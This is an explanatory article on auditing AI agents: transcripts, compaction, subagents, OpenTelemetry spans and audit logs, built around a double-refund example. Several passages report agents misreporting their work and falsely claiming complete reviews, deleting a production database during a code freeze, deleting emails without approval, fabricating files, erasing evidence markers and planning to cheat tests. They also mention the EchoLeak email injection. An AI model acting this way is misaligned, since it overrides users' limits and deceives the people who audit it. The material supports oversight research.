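# Reconstructing what an AI agent did: tool-use traces in OpenTelemetry, Phoenix, Langfuse and Weave, and append-only audit logs

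## Agents, tool calls and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on the results. A tool can be almost any function, such as running a shell command, editing a file, querying a database or sending a payment. A language model without tools only produces text, but an agent's mistake can delete a customer's data or pay the wrong person, and someone will then have to use records to establish what the agent did. Several programs write these records, for different readers, and mistaking one kind of record for another causes a good deal of confusion.

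### How an agent acts

The model does not carry out the actions itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes a division of labour in which the developer specifies the available operations and the model chooses when to call them, but "never runs anything on its own". The program that does the running is the *harness*. One pass through the loop goes like this:

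1. The harness sends the model the user's message together with a list of tools. Each tool has a name and a schema, which lays down what arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
3. The harness extracts the arguments and runs the function, which reads or changes some outside system.
4. The harness adds the function's output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
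5. The model either requests another tool call, and the cycle repeats, or writes a message to the user, and the turn ends.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how each call and its output carry the same identifier, so that anyone reading the conversation later can pair them up. An agent might make hundreds of calls in a single turn, but the turn still ends with one message to the user. That message is often a sentence saying that the work is complete, although a coding agent's main output is usually the files it has changed.

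Requesting a tool call and executing it are separate events. If the harness refuses a call or crashes before running it, the request remains in the conversation. The model receives only the tool's schema and the function's output, so it can detect effects missing from that output only by calling another tool.

Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers rather than in the developer's harness. The developer's program usually receives the calls and their results after the tools have run. The developer cannot make a first-hand record of these executions and has to rely on Anthropic's.

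### A refund paid twice

Suppose a support agent must refund 40 euros on order 1042. Its first refund call times out after the payment service has paid. The agent retries and the second call succeeds. It then tells the customer that it made one refund, although 80 euros have left the account.

A program can record such a run at four points: the request, when the model asks for the call; the execution, when the harness runs it; the effect, when the outside system changes; and the report, when the agent tells the user what it did. Here there were two requests, two executions and two payments, but the agent reported only one refund. The trouble arose when the harness timed out waiting for the payment service to reply. A timeout means only that no answer arrived within the time allowed, so the harness had no way to distinguish a service that had done nothing from one that had paid and was slow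 to reply.

People who test agents know well that an agent's report may not match what happened. Salesforce's engineering blog points out that two agents can both write "Your refund has been processed" when only one of them has processed a refund. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, makes the same distinction. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the *outcome* is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide's sample test for a refund task checks that the refund's status is "processed" as well as whether the agent showed empathy. As written, though, the test doesn't limit the number of refunds.

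Retrying is a sensible response to most failures, since most failed calls have changed nothing. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, distinguish retrying from recovery because a retry helps an agent finish its task but may make matters worse if a refund has already gone out or an email has been sent. Whether a retry was harmless depends on what the earlier call changed, so an investigator needs a record of that effect as well as records of the two calls.

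### Who writes which record

The *transcript* is the ordered list of messages the model receives and produces, including the tool calls it requests and their results. The harness assembles it so that the model can take the next step. The user typically sees only part of it, the *visible conversation*.

Anthropic uses "trace" and "trajectory" as other names for the transcript, as do many people who work on agents. In software monitoring, *trace* has a different meaning. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common formats and libraries for monitoring data, defines a trace in its *Observability primer* as the path of a single request through the several services that handle it. A trace consists of *spans*, each of which records one operation with its start and end. Code inside the harness, or inside a library that the harness uses, produces the spans while the operations run and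 sends them to a *backend*, such as Phoenix, Langfuse or Weave, that stores and displays them. An agent run can leave a complete transcript but no trace, or a trace that records every operation but none of the text that passed between user and model.

An *application log* is simpler. OpenTelemetry's *Logs* defines a log as "a timestamped text record", with or without a fixed structure, and most programming languages have a built-in way to write one. It contains only the lines a programmer thought worth writing. The harness and the refund function may each have their own log.

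An *audit log* is defined more by its purpose than by its format. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as a chronological record of system activities, including who accessed the system and what operations took place. Its stricter definition of an *audit trail* requires the record to be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of the events around an operation, from beginning to result. Whether a log meets that standard depends on what it records, not on whether its name includes "audit".

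The last of the five is the *downstream record*, which the system that the tool acted on keeps as part of its normal operation. Examples are a payment ledger and a database's own log of changes. A downstream record is the only one of the five that originates where the effect happened, and the agent's harness has no part in writing it. But it may not identify the agent. Accountants need a ledger to show which account paid whom, but they may never have needed it to show which agent sent the instruction, or that an agent was involved at all.

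| Record | Who writes it | Main readers | Points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The harness, from the messages it exchanges with the model | The model at its next step; developers | Request and report; execution only through the returned result |
| Trace | Monitoring code in the harness and its libraries | Developers and operators | Request and execution; effect only if the outside system also produces spans |
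| Application log | The harness or the tool, wherever a programmer added a line | Programmers and operators | Mostly execution |
| Audit log | The harness, or a control point between it and the tools | Auditors, investigators, parties to a dispute | Request and execution, with the authority for them |
| Downstream record | The outside system | That system's owners, such as accountants | Effect |

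The boundaries between these kinds of record are less clear in practice than in a table. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, use "activity log" for a record of all the inputs and outputs of every component of an agent. This includes the transcript and whatever passed through filters, parsers and other code around the model. They still find it insufficient for investigating an incident, and want developers to keep information about each tool as well: what the agent attempted with it, how the agent got access, what errors arose, and the state of the tool before, during and after the interaction (such as the contents of a shopping cart). The activity log contains much of this information, but not all of it. For example, if an agent works in a browser and its log consists of screenshots, the log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection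 policy in an earlier session.

No single program can write all the records, so the work has to be divided. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that an agent's developers build the logging, covering tool calls, their parameters and their outcomes, and that the organisations deploying the agent configure the logging for their own setting and protect the logs against tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their records coherent.

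### Debugging and audit

Developers mostly read these records to find out why something failed. They built the system, have little reason to suspect the log, and can often fill a gap by running the task again. An auditor needs to know what the agent did, on whose authority, and whether the record is trustworthy. The auditor may be an outsider, perhaps investigating a complaint, and can't reliably fill gaps by running the agent again, because it may behave differently today than it did last month.

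The distinction between debugging logs and audit logs is older than AI agents. *Lessons in logging* (2023), a blog post by the security consultancy Latacora, says that companies keep server and application logs mainly for monitoring and debugging, and that these uses don't always overlap with auditing. Latacora is fine with a small company using the same logs for both, but expects it to outgrow this eventually and need separate audit trails.

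Shi and DiFranzo apply the same argument to agents. They note that a history of tool calls may show that a message was sent, but not which user request authorised that recipient, which policy permitted the message, or who could retract it. A developer can fix a bug without that information. To see how common the imbalance is, they reviewed 63 public artifacts about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Of these, 37 clearly described traces or comparable monitoring, but only 2 clearly described a way to undo or repair an action, and 1 a way for an affected person to challenge it. The sample is hand-picked and one person did the main coding, but the counts are still decent evidence of what the field pays attention to. They are weak evidence of what companies log, because published descriptions may leave out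 parts of the systems.

A more exact account of what an auditor needs comes from Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*. They write the verdict of an audit as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where *s* is the action under examination, *c* the context in which it took place, *ν* the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, *r* the component or chain of components responsible, and *σ* the guarantee that protects the record from alteration. Each slot can go unfilled while the others look fine. Suppose a log has an entry for a database query but omits the query's arguments and the data that came back. The action is in the record, and nobody can reconstruct it.

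The slot for context best shows how auditing differs from debugging. In one scenario, an agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the log records both steps. The log omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that the agent then changed the text and got a human's approval on the second attempt. A developer would see a successful run with nothing to fix. An auditor would want to know whether the second email was a legitimate correction or a way around the check, but couldn't tell from the log.

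Nian and colleagues also prove a small proposition about the slot for compliance. If checking a policy requires a certain field, and none of the entries that could bear on the policy contains that field, the result is ⊥ (undecidable) rather than "comply" or "violate". They concede that the proposition is not deep, but it means that logging more events without the required field does not help. If a company requires a supervisor's approval for every payment and its log has no field for approvals, even a million entries cannot show whether the payments complied. Someone has to choose the fields before an incident, based on what an auditor will need to check.

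*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows what such a choice might look like, in a template for logging a task that one agent hands to another. Several of its fields would also fit in a trace: a timestamp, a duration, an error code, and the identifiers that link the entry to a span and that span's parent. The template adds the calling agent's verified identity and the list of permissions under which it acted, which an auditor asking about authority would look for. But it has no field for the arguments, so an entry for a payment would have no place for the amount. The outcome can be "completed", "failed" or "rejected", with no value for a call whose answer never arrived.

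Auditors often have to work from logs held by the organisation whose agent is under suspicion, and a log that its owner can edit undetected is poor evidence in a dispute with that owner. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: no protection, logs that only accept additions, hash chains (in which each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before), and digitally signed entries. They reviewed existing approaches ranging from safety benchmarks to monitoring tools and audit frameworks, and found only two that offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

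## Why a conversation transcript is not enough

When an agent has done something wrong, people usually read the conversation first. It already exists, it is in plain language, and it often seems to answer the question. The argument against stopping there has four premises:

1. A transcript records what the model requested and what came back, not what changed in the outside world.
2. The harness may shorten a transcript that has grown too long, and a subagent (another agent to which the first hands part of its work) keeps a transcript of its own.
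3. A transcript often lacks times, identities, software versions and permissions.
4. The model's account of its own actions can be false.

A transcript alone can't establish what an agent did. Each reason for this applies to some transcripts, but the reasons aren't equally serious, partly because people use "transcript" for both the visible conversation and the full list of messages. A false account from the model is a serious problem for someone who has only the visible conversation, but someone with the full list can compare that account with the earlier tool calls.

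### Two readings of the double refund

In the example of the refund paid twice, the visible conversation has two messages. The customer asks for 40 euros back on order 1042, and the agent replies that it has made one refund of 40 euros. A reader would conclude that the agent called the payment service once and that 40 euros left the account. Both conclusions are wrong, and nothing in the messages would lead a reader to suspect that.

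The full transcript has six entries:

1. the customer's request
2. a call to the refund function, for order 1042 and 40 euros
3. the result of that call, a timeout error
4. a second call with the same arguments
5. the result of the second call, a successful refund of 40 euros
6. the agent's message to the customer

This version shows two attempts, the first of which ended in a timeout error. A timeout doesn't establish whether the payment went through, so the most a reader can conclude from the transcript is that the customer received either 40 or 80 euros, which is a good reason to check the payment ledger. A reader who assumes the first payment failed will get the number of calls right but the amount wrong, because the customer actually received 80 euros.

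The agent had the first five entries when it wrote its message, and it drew the same wrong conclusion from them as the hasty reader did.

### What comes back and what changes

A tool's output includes only what the tool's author chose to include, so it may not show what the tool did. Anthropic's testing guide mentions WebArena, a set of test tasks for agents that use a web browser. When a task involves placing an order, WebArena checks the shop's own data to confirm that the order exists, because a confirmation page can appear even if no order was placed. The agent's transcript would include that page but wouldn't show that the order was missing.

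Actions can also have effects that nobody requested. In *module shadowing*, someone plants a file in a project under the same name as a software library, so a program that tries to load the library runs the planted file instead. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) reports 62 trials in which a coding agent set off planted code. The agent's final report mentioned the security issue in only 13 of them, and some of those reports falsely denied that the code had run.

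Inspecting the workspace afterwards also couldn't reliably show whether the planted code had run. The code left a marker file when it ran, but the model GPT-5.6-luna deleted the marker in one trial and overwrote it with a task summary in another. In a trial where the code never ran, the agent happened to write its own report to the marker's location. The researchers could tell these cases apart because independent file-system logs still held evidence of the execution after the agent had changed the files.

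Checking the end state, the usual remedy for an unreliable transcript, can fail too. If a colleague had noticed the double refund and quietly taken 40 euros back, the account balance would look right, but the ledger would still list three transactions. An investigator needs a record of the changes as they happened.

For some tools, though, the result and the effect are nearly the same. When an agent reads a file, the effect that matters is that the text enters the transcript. Even the refund function could have returned the total refunded on the order so far. The fifth entry would then have read 80 euros and exposed the double payment. The agent could also have looked up the order after the timeout, which would have added the answer to the transcript. The premise holds in general, but the people who write the tools decide how much it matters.

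### Compaction and subagents

Every language model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take in at once. A long run eventually exceeds it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cursor, OpenHands and OpenCode among the harnesses that mostly respond with some form of *compaction*. Near the limit, the harness has a model summarise the work so far, discards the existing context and continues from the summary.

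The summary is meant to help the agent finish its task rather than to help an investigator, and it can leave out important instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools for listing, reading and deleting emails. They asked it to suggest deletions and told it not to act until they approved. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The researchers then sent a scripted message telling the agent to carry on, without authorising any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction to wait.

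In one session the summary went further and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten. An investigator who had only the context after compaction would think the agent had done what its user asked, and would blame the user.

Wang and colleagues then tested a wider range of compactors on constraints they had inserted into long conversations. The compactors kept 17% of them on average. For constraints that people had written into real software issues, none kept more than 28.6%. Losses were much smaller when the text was short, with retention reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one dataset. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors in the summary can't be detected from the compacted context alone, so an investigator can't spot the losses by reading it closely.

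Compaction removes text from the model's context, but the harness can still keep the original on disk. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* includes a test of a version that does this, and it did not consistently improve the agents' work over an ordinary summary. For two models with context windows of a million tokens, moving the point of compaction between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens also made no meaningful difference to performance. A developer who looks only at performance therefore has little reason to keep the discarded text. An investigator needs to know whether the harness compacted the run and whether the original survives.

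Subagents cause a different gap, because the main agent's transcript typically contains the task it handed over and the answer it received, while the subagent's own tool calls are in another file. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured which files coding agents had read during a review. The command-line programs tested store subagent activity in different ways, so the researchers had to merge the subagents' sessions into each run's transcript before counting. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated work in 61 of 100 runs, and GLM-5.3 in 74. If the researchers had read only the main transcripts, they could have accused agents of skipping files that a subagent had read.

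Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. These claims appear in the main transcript as ordinary tool results.

### Times, identities and permissions

A harness can leave out of the transcript when each message arrived, which version of the harness sent it and whose credentials the refund function used, because the model needs only its messages in the right order to take the next step. These omissions make the transcript harder to match with other records. If the same customer had also received a legitimate refund of 40 euros that day, the ledger would list three equal payments, and without times or a shared identifier nobody could tell which two came from the agent's calls.

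Real transcripts have these gaps. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions, most of them chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and left in public repositories. The researchers could not identify the agent in 9,114 sessions (44%) because early SpecStory exports did not record it. The exports did not record the model at all. They did include timestamps, so the missing details vary by export format.

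Missing material also misleads readers of the transcript. Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which an agent's behaviour clashed with what the developer wanted. The first pass produced 29,896 records, and a second pass that checked each record against its evidence kept only 16,118. The researchers inspected 100 of the first-pass records by hand and found two recurring kinds of error. GPT-5.4 flagged behaviour that the developer had never complained about, or it marked the agent as at fault on the basis of things that weren't in the log, such as project files or omitted tool calls.

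A harness can change an agent's behaviour through instructions that the user never sees. Smyth and colleagues cite a July 2026 bug report in which a user said that version 2.1.219 of Claude Code included an instruction for Opus 5, and no other model, not to call subagents unless the user requested it. If the report is right, two people could give the same agent the same task and get different behaviour, and an export without the version or the hidden instructions would not explain why. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to name the exact version of the model and of the system around it, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. They also want developers to store logs with timestamps and anonymised identifiers for the user and the session.

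This is the easiest of the four premises to remedy, because a developer can add most of these fields to the transcript file. Permissions are harder to record. The instructions to the model may limit refunds to 100 euros while the payment service accepts any amount from the agent's account. The transcript would contain the instruction but not the limit that the payment service actually enforced.

### False accounts of what was done

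An agent can also describe its actions wrongly when the correct information is right there in its context. *MCAIR* (2026) defines one such failure with two judgements, each of which equals 1 if the task counts as complete and 0 if it does not. One judgement, φ_exec, rests on the run's trajectory τ, and the other, φ_report, on the final report R. For a task x, the report is unfaithful when

φ_report(x, R) > φ_exec(x, τ)

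An agent that fails and admits it is therefore faithful. The definition sensibly doesn't require intent to deceive, because a list of messages is rarely enough to tell what a model intended. But a judge applying it would probably miss the double refund. The second call succeeded and the agent reported success, so the judge could easily put both values at 1. Because the trajectory contains no confirmation of the first payment, comparing the agent's report with it can't reveal that the refund was paid twice.

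In April 2025, the research group Transluce drew attention to models claiming actions they never took when it published an investigation of truthfulness in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Smyth and colleagues list it among the investigations that confirmed this behavior. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

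The best-known case from actual use came three months later. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, and wiped out data on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. In social media posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback and it worked. Replit's documentation, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, listed database changes among the things that a rollback reverses.

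The agent told Lemkin that it had deleted the database and that the loss was permanent. Checking each claim took evidence from outside the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, and the successful rollback disproved the claim that the loss was permanent. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback also reverses the AI's conversation context, so recovering the data may remove part of the agent's working transcript. Most of the public evidence consists of Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, which are weak evidence of which commands the agent ran.

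Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) later measured such behaviour more systematically in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, giving 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or mismatched sources of information. The agents typically hid the problem, for example by guessing results or fabricating local files. Fabricated files are especially troublesome because an investigator may mistake them for independent evidence. In the real sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of misalignment episodes, and that share grew even as the overall rate of misalignment fell. Their data include only episodes in which the developer objected, so false reports that nobody noticed are missing.

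The study by Smyth and colleagues is the most useful of these because the tasks were feasible and the tools worked. They asked twelve models to review sets of documents or code in five scenarios, and ran each model 20 times per scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. Every set of files fitted within the models' context windows. They counted a file as read if a single line unique to it had appeared in a tool result. Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs.

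An incomplete review would have done little harm if the agent had disclosed it. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in a further 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. The runs with explicit claims missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. OpenAI's training remedy for o3 doesn't seem to have solved the problem. The later GPT-5.6 models claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%. Smyth and colleagues designed their scenarios to demand thoroughness and warn against applying the rates to all agentic work. Even so, every model was misleading in at least 59% of its incomplete runs, and I would not expect easier tasks to bring that rate to zero.

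METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases of more serious behaviour, in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, collected them for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's published documentation of its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post, and 2 from companies that wished to remain anonymous. In 25 cases the agent combined deception with overreach, which means knowingly going beyond its task. In 5, it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

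None of the 44 agents effectively erased evidence from transcripts or other logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in such a collection, and METR says it can't rule out worse incidents that companies failed to notice or report. METR later found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

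### What the agent did and why it did it

Even a perfect record of an agent's actions does not show why the agent took them. The transcript is often the only record with any evidence of this, because it can include the reasoning that many models write before they act. In the module shadowing trials, agents expressed awareness of the risk somewhere in the trajectory in 46 of the 62 cases where the planted code ran, and explicitly recognised the mechanism in 28. Their final reports disclosed the security issue in only 13 cases. Ezell and colleagues give another example, in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote out a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the software tests.

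A model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has omitted the cause. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports such omissions. An older method is to shorten the written reasoning or insert mistakes into it and see whether the answer changes. In Claude models, how much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied considerably from task to task.

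*Lie to Me* (2026) extends this work to a wide range of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Earlier studies had covered at most four models each. Its premise is that people can use reasoning as a safety check only if the reasoning is faithful, and that nobody had compared the major open-weight families on this. Training can make matters worse, as Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that models penalised for reasoning about cheating may learn to hide the behaviour.

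An agent's written reasoning is a good source of hypotheses about its motive, but weak proof of them. If the refund agent wrote in its reasoning that the first call failed, that is decent evidence that it mistook the timeout for a failure, particularly since it then retried the call. Explanations that an agent gives afterwards deserve less trust. When Lemkin questioned Replit's agent after the deletion, it said that it had panicked, but no other public record supports that explanation. An investigator can still establish from the tool call whether the agent requested the deletion, without knowing the motive.

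### When a transcript is enough

Much of the evidence against transcripts comes from transcripts. Smyth and colleagues caught the false claims by comparing each final message with the tool calls and results in the same run, and they could calculate which files an agent had touched without relying on a model's judgement. Their finding is strong evidence against trusting the visible conversation alone, but the full transcript was enough to expose the false claims. Models' false accounts of their actions are therefore a weak argument against relying on a complete transcript, unless the agent or somebody else has falsified the tool calls too.

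A complete transcript is also the best record of what influenced an agent. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues explain that the public advisories describe what happened but not how and why the assistant complied. To find that out, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning. A payment ledger or a database log would not help with this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to have access that includes complete transcripts or environments, and to be able to run the models involved.

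A transcript is enough to show what the agent requested, what it received and what it told the user, provided that the harness kept the original text and the subagents' sessions and nobody has reason to doubt the file. It can also show what changed in the world if the tool results contain the disputed fact, as they would have if the refund function had returned the order's total. A transcript is usually enough for a developer debugging a file review, but not for an accountant asking how much money left the account after a timeout, or for a customer in a dispute with the company that keeps the file.

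Adding a trace doesn't automatically help. If it comes from the same harness as the transcript, both records contain the same timeout and neither confirms the first payment. If a span is missing, the trace may contain less than the transcript. A trace is still useful for details that transcripts tend to lack, especially the start and end times of each call and identifiers that an investigator can look up in another system's records.

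## What an OpenTelemetry trace records about a tool call

OpenTelemetry standardises the form of a span and, separately, its vocabulary. The form is the same for a web request, a database query or an agent's refund. It has been stable for years, and most monitoring products can read it. The vocabulary comes from *semantic conventions*, documents that set out how a span for each kind of operation should be named and which attributes it should have. The conventions for generative AI are much newer and still changing. Under their default settings, a trace of the double refund would show that the refund function ran twice and that the first run timed out, but it would omit the order number and the amount.

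### The parts of a span

To record an operation, code opens a span when the operation begins and closes it when the operation ends. The span has:

- a *trace identifier* (32 hexadecimal digits), which all the spans in a trace share
- a *span identifier* (16 hexadecimal digits) of its own
- the identifier of its *parent*, the span of the operation that started this one; the first span in a trace, the *root*, has no parent
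- a *name* and a *kind*; the kind is "client" for a call to another system, "server" for the handling of such a call, and "internal" for work inside one program (two more kinds cover message queues)
- a *start time* and an *end time*, from the clock of the machine that ran the code
- a *status*, which is Unset, Ok or Error
- *attributes*, such as the name of a tool
- *events*, which are notes with a time of their own, such as an error message that appeared halfway through

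A backend receives the spans in no particular order and rebuilds the tree from their parent identifiers. The tree shows which operation started which, but not why. Two refund calls under the same parent look alike whether the second is a retry of the first or a separate refund for another order.

Instrumentation, the code that produces the spans, normally leaves a successful operation's status at Unset, because OpenTelemetry reserves Ok for developers who want to declare a success explicitly. A "successful" span is therefore usually one with no recorded error. Under OpenTelemetry's general guidance, instrumentation also shouldn't mark an operation as failed because of an error that it handled or retried. In the refund example, the first call's span has the status Error, but the span for the whole run should stay Unset, so someone who searches only for failed runs won't find this one.

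### From the harness to the backend

A span passes through several pieces of software before anyone can look at it:

1. *Instrumentation* in the harness, or in a library that the harness uses, opens and closes the span.
2. A *processor* in the same program takes the finished span and usually groups it with others.
3. An *exporter* converts the group into a standard format, normally the OpenTelemetry Protocol (OTLP), and sends it over the network.
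4. A *collector*, a separate and optional program, receives spans from many sources. It can filter them, add or remove attributes, and forward them.
5. The backend stores the spans and displays them.

The organisation that runs the agent usually controls the first four stages, and often the fifth. It may alter the data on the way for good reasons, for example to remove card numbers in the collector, but the backend then holds an edited copy of what the harness recorded.

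If no instrumentation covers an operation in the first stage, the later stages can't recover it. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an article by the database company Greptime, shows how a developer can turn on instrumentation for OpenAI's Python library with one line of code, which produces spans for calls to the model. The refund function is the developer's own code, so it needs its own instrumentation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that application code often runs tools directly, and encourages developers to instrument by hand any tool calls that automatic instrumentation misses. With only the one line, a developer may have a trace of every model call but no span for either refund.

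A program can also contain tracing code that records nothing. Kludex (2026) proposed adding OpenTelemetry to a Python library that agents use to reach outside tools. Every installation would include the tracing interface, but it does nothing until the user configures the part of OpenTelemetry that records and exports spans. An investigator who finds OpenTelemetry among a program's dependencies still has to check whether anyone configured it to record spans.

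### Carrying the trace into another service

If the harness and the payment service each produced spans without any shared identifier, the result would be two unrelated traces. The usual link between them is `traceparent`, an HTTP header from Trace Context, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The header on the first refund request might be:

`00-7c1e5a90d2b84f36a1c05e9b3d7f2648-b07e4d19c3528fa6-01`

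The `traceparent` header has four parts, separated by hyphens: the format version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the span making the request, and a set of flags. A flags value of 01 means the caller may have recorded the trace.

If the payment service also uses OpenTelemetry, it reads the header and opens a server span with the same trace identifier and with `b07e4d19c3528fa6` as the parent. The header contains only identifiers. Each program exports its own spans, and a backend that receives both sets can put them into one tree. (An HTTP library often adds a client span between the two, in which case the header contains that span's identifier. The refund example leaves this span out.)

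A single tree is unlikely to include an outside payment company's internal spans, because the company has little reason to send them to a customer's backend. If the company logs the trace identifier from the header, an investigator can still ask for the matching entry. But the header doesn't prove who sent the request, because any program can put any value in it.

### Model calls and agent runs

The three operations in the generative-AI conventions that matter most for following an agent are model calls, agent runs, and tool executions. The conventions give each attribute a requirement level. Instrumentation must always supply a *required* attribute, and must supply a *conditionally required* one when a stated condition holds. It should supply a *recommended* attribute by default if the value is readily available, and an *opt-in* attribute only if the user has turned it on.

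The span for a model call is named after the operation and the model, as in `chat gpt-4o`. The only required attributes are the operation and the provider. The provider's name is a best guess, because many companies offer their models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, and the instrumentation may not distinguish between them. The recommended attributes include the number of input and output tokens, the temperature and the model that produced the response, which can differ from the one the harness requested. For example, Greptime explains that `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` may answer a request for `gpt-4o`.

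Another recommended attribute, the *finish reason*, records why the model stopped generating. In Greptime's examples it is `tool_calls` when the model requested a tool and `stop` when it finished its answer. With content capture off, this may be the only sign in the trace that the model requested a tool. If the harness then refuses the call, there is no execution to record, and an investigator would see that the model had requested a tool but not which one.

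An `invoke_agent` span covers a whole run, with the model calls and tool executions beneath it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the agent's name, version and conversation identifier when they are available. It assigns an internal span to an agent that runs inside the calling program and a client span to one that runs on a remote service. For a remote agent, an investigator can see from the caller's trace how long the call took, but can't see the agent's tool calls unless the remote service contributes its own spans.

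If the instrumentation passes the trace along to a subagent, the subagent's `invoke_agent` span appears in the same tree beneath the main agent's span, with the subagent's tool calls beneath it. An investigator could then find the files a subagent read without first merging separate session files.

### The `execute_tool` span

The harness's own instrumentation should produce an `execute_tool` span each time the harness runs a tool. Its kind is internal. The conventions list eight attributes, which would have these values for the first refund call:

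| Attribute | Requirement level | Value for the first refund |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | `execute_tool` |
| `error.type` | Conditionally required, if the operation ended in an error | `timeout` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended | `issue_refund` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended, if available | `call_1` |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | Recommended, if available | `function` |
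| `gen_ai.tool.description` | Recommended, if available | "Refund a customer's order" |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-in | order 1042, 40 euros |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in | none |

These levels come from a text older than version 1.41 of the conventions. That text only recommended recording the tool's name, so a span could conform to the standard without identifying the tool. According to Greptime, version 1.41 requires the span's name to include the tool's name, as in `execute_tool issue_refund`.

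The call identifier is the most useful attribute for matching a trace with a transcript, because the transcript uses the same identifier to pair each request with its result. When the model retries a call, it makes a new request with a new identifier. If one identifier appears on two `execute_tool` spans, the harness may have run the same request twice, perhaps because it retried without involving the model.

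The type can be `function`, `extension` or `datastore`. The client program runs a `function` with arguments from the agent. An `extension` runs on the agent's side and calls outside systems directly. A `datastore` is a source the agent queries for information. The description explains the tool to the model. It can also help an outsider understand an obscure tool name, but it describes what the developer meant the tool to do, which may differ from what the code does.

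`error.type` should contain a short, standard label such as an error code or the name of an exception, with `_OTHER` as the fallback. Short labels make it easy to count the timeouts in a month. They also omit detail, so a service that rejected the refund and one that had already paid it might both appear as `500`, the general HTTP code for a server error.

The result attribute applies only if the execution succeeded, so for the first refund it would be empty even with content capture on. If the payment service had sent back an error message such as "refund already in progress", the developer would have to record it somewhere else, such as the span's status description or an event.

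Nothing in the list identifies the user the tool ran for, the account whose credentials it used, or the person who approved the call. Developers can add attributes for these, but they will choose different names, so an auditor will have to learn each system's names. For tools that a model provider runs on its own servers, the harness can at best copy the provider's report of the call into the trace.

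### Three ways to handle content

A tool call's arguments and results are opt-in and carry a warning because they may contain sensitive information. The same applies to the model's instructions and the messages it receives and produces. Instrumentation should not capture this text by default, but should let users turn capture on. OpenTelemetry gives storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules as reasons, and describes three patterns for handling the model's inputs and outputs.

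The first pattern, and the default, is to record none of it. The trace then consists of names, times, identifiers, counts and errors.

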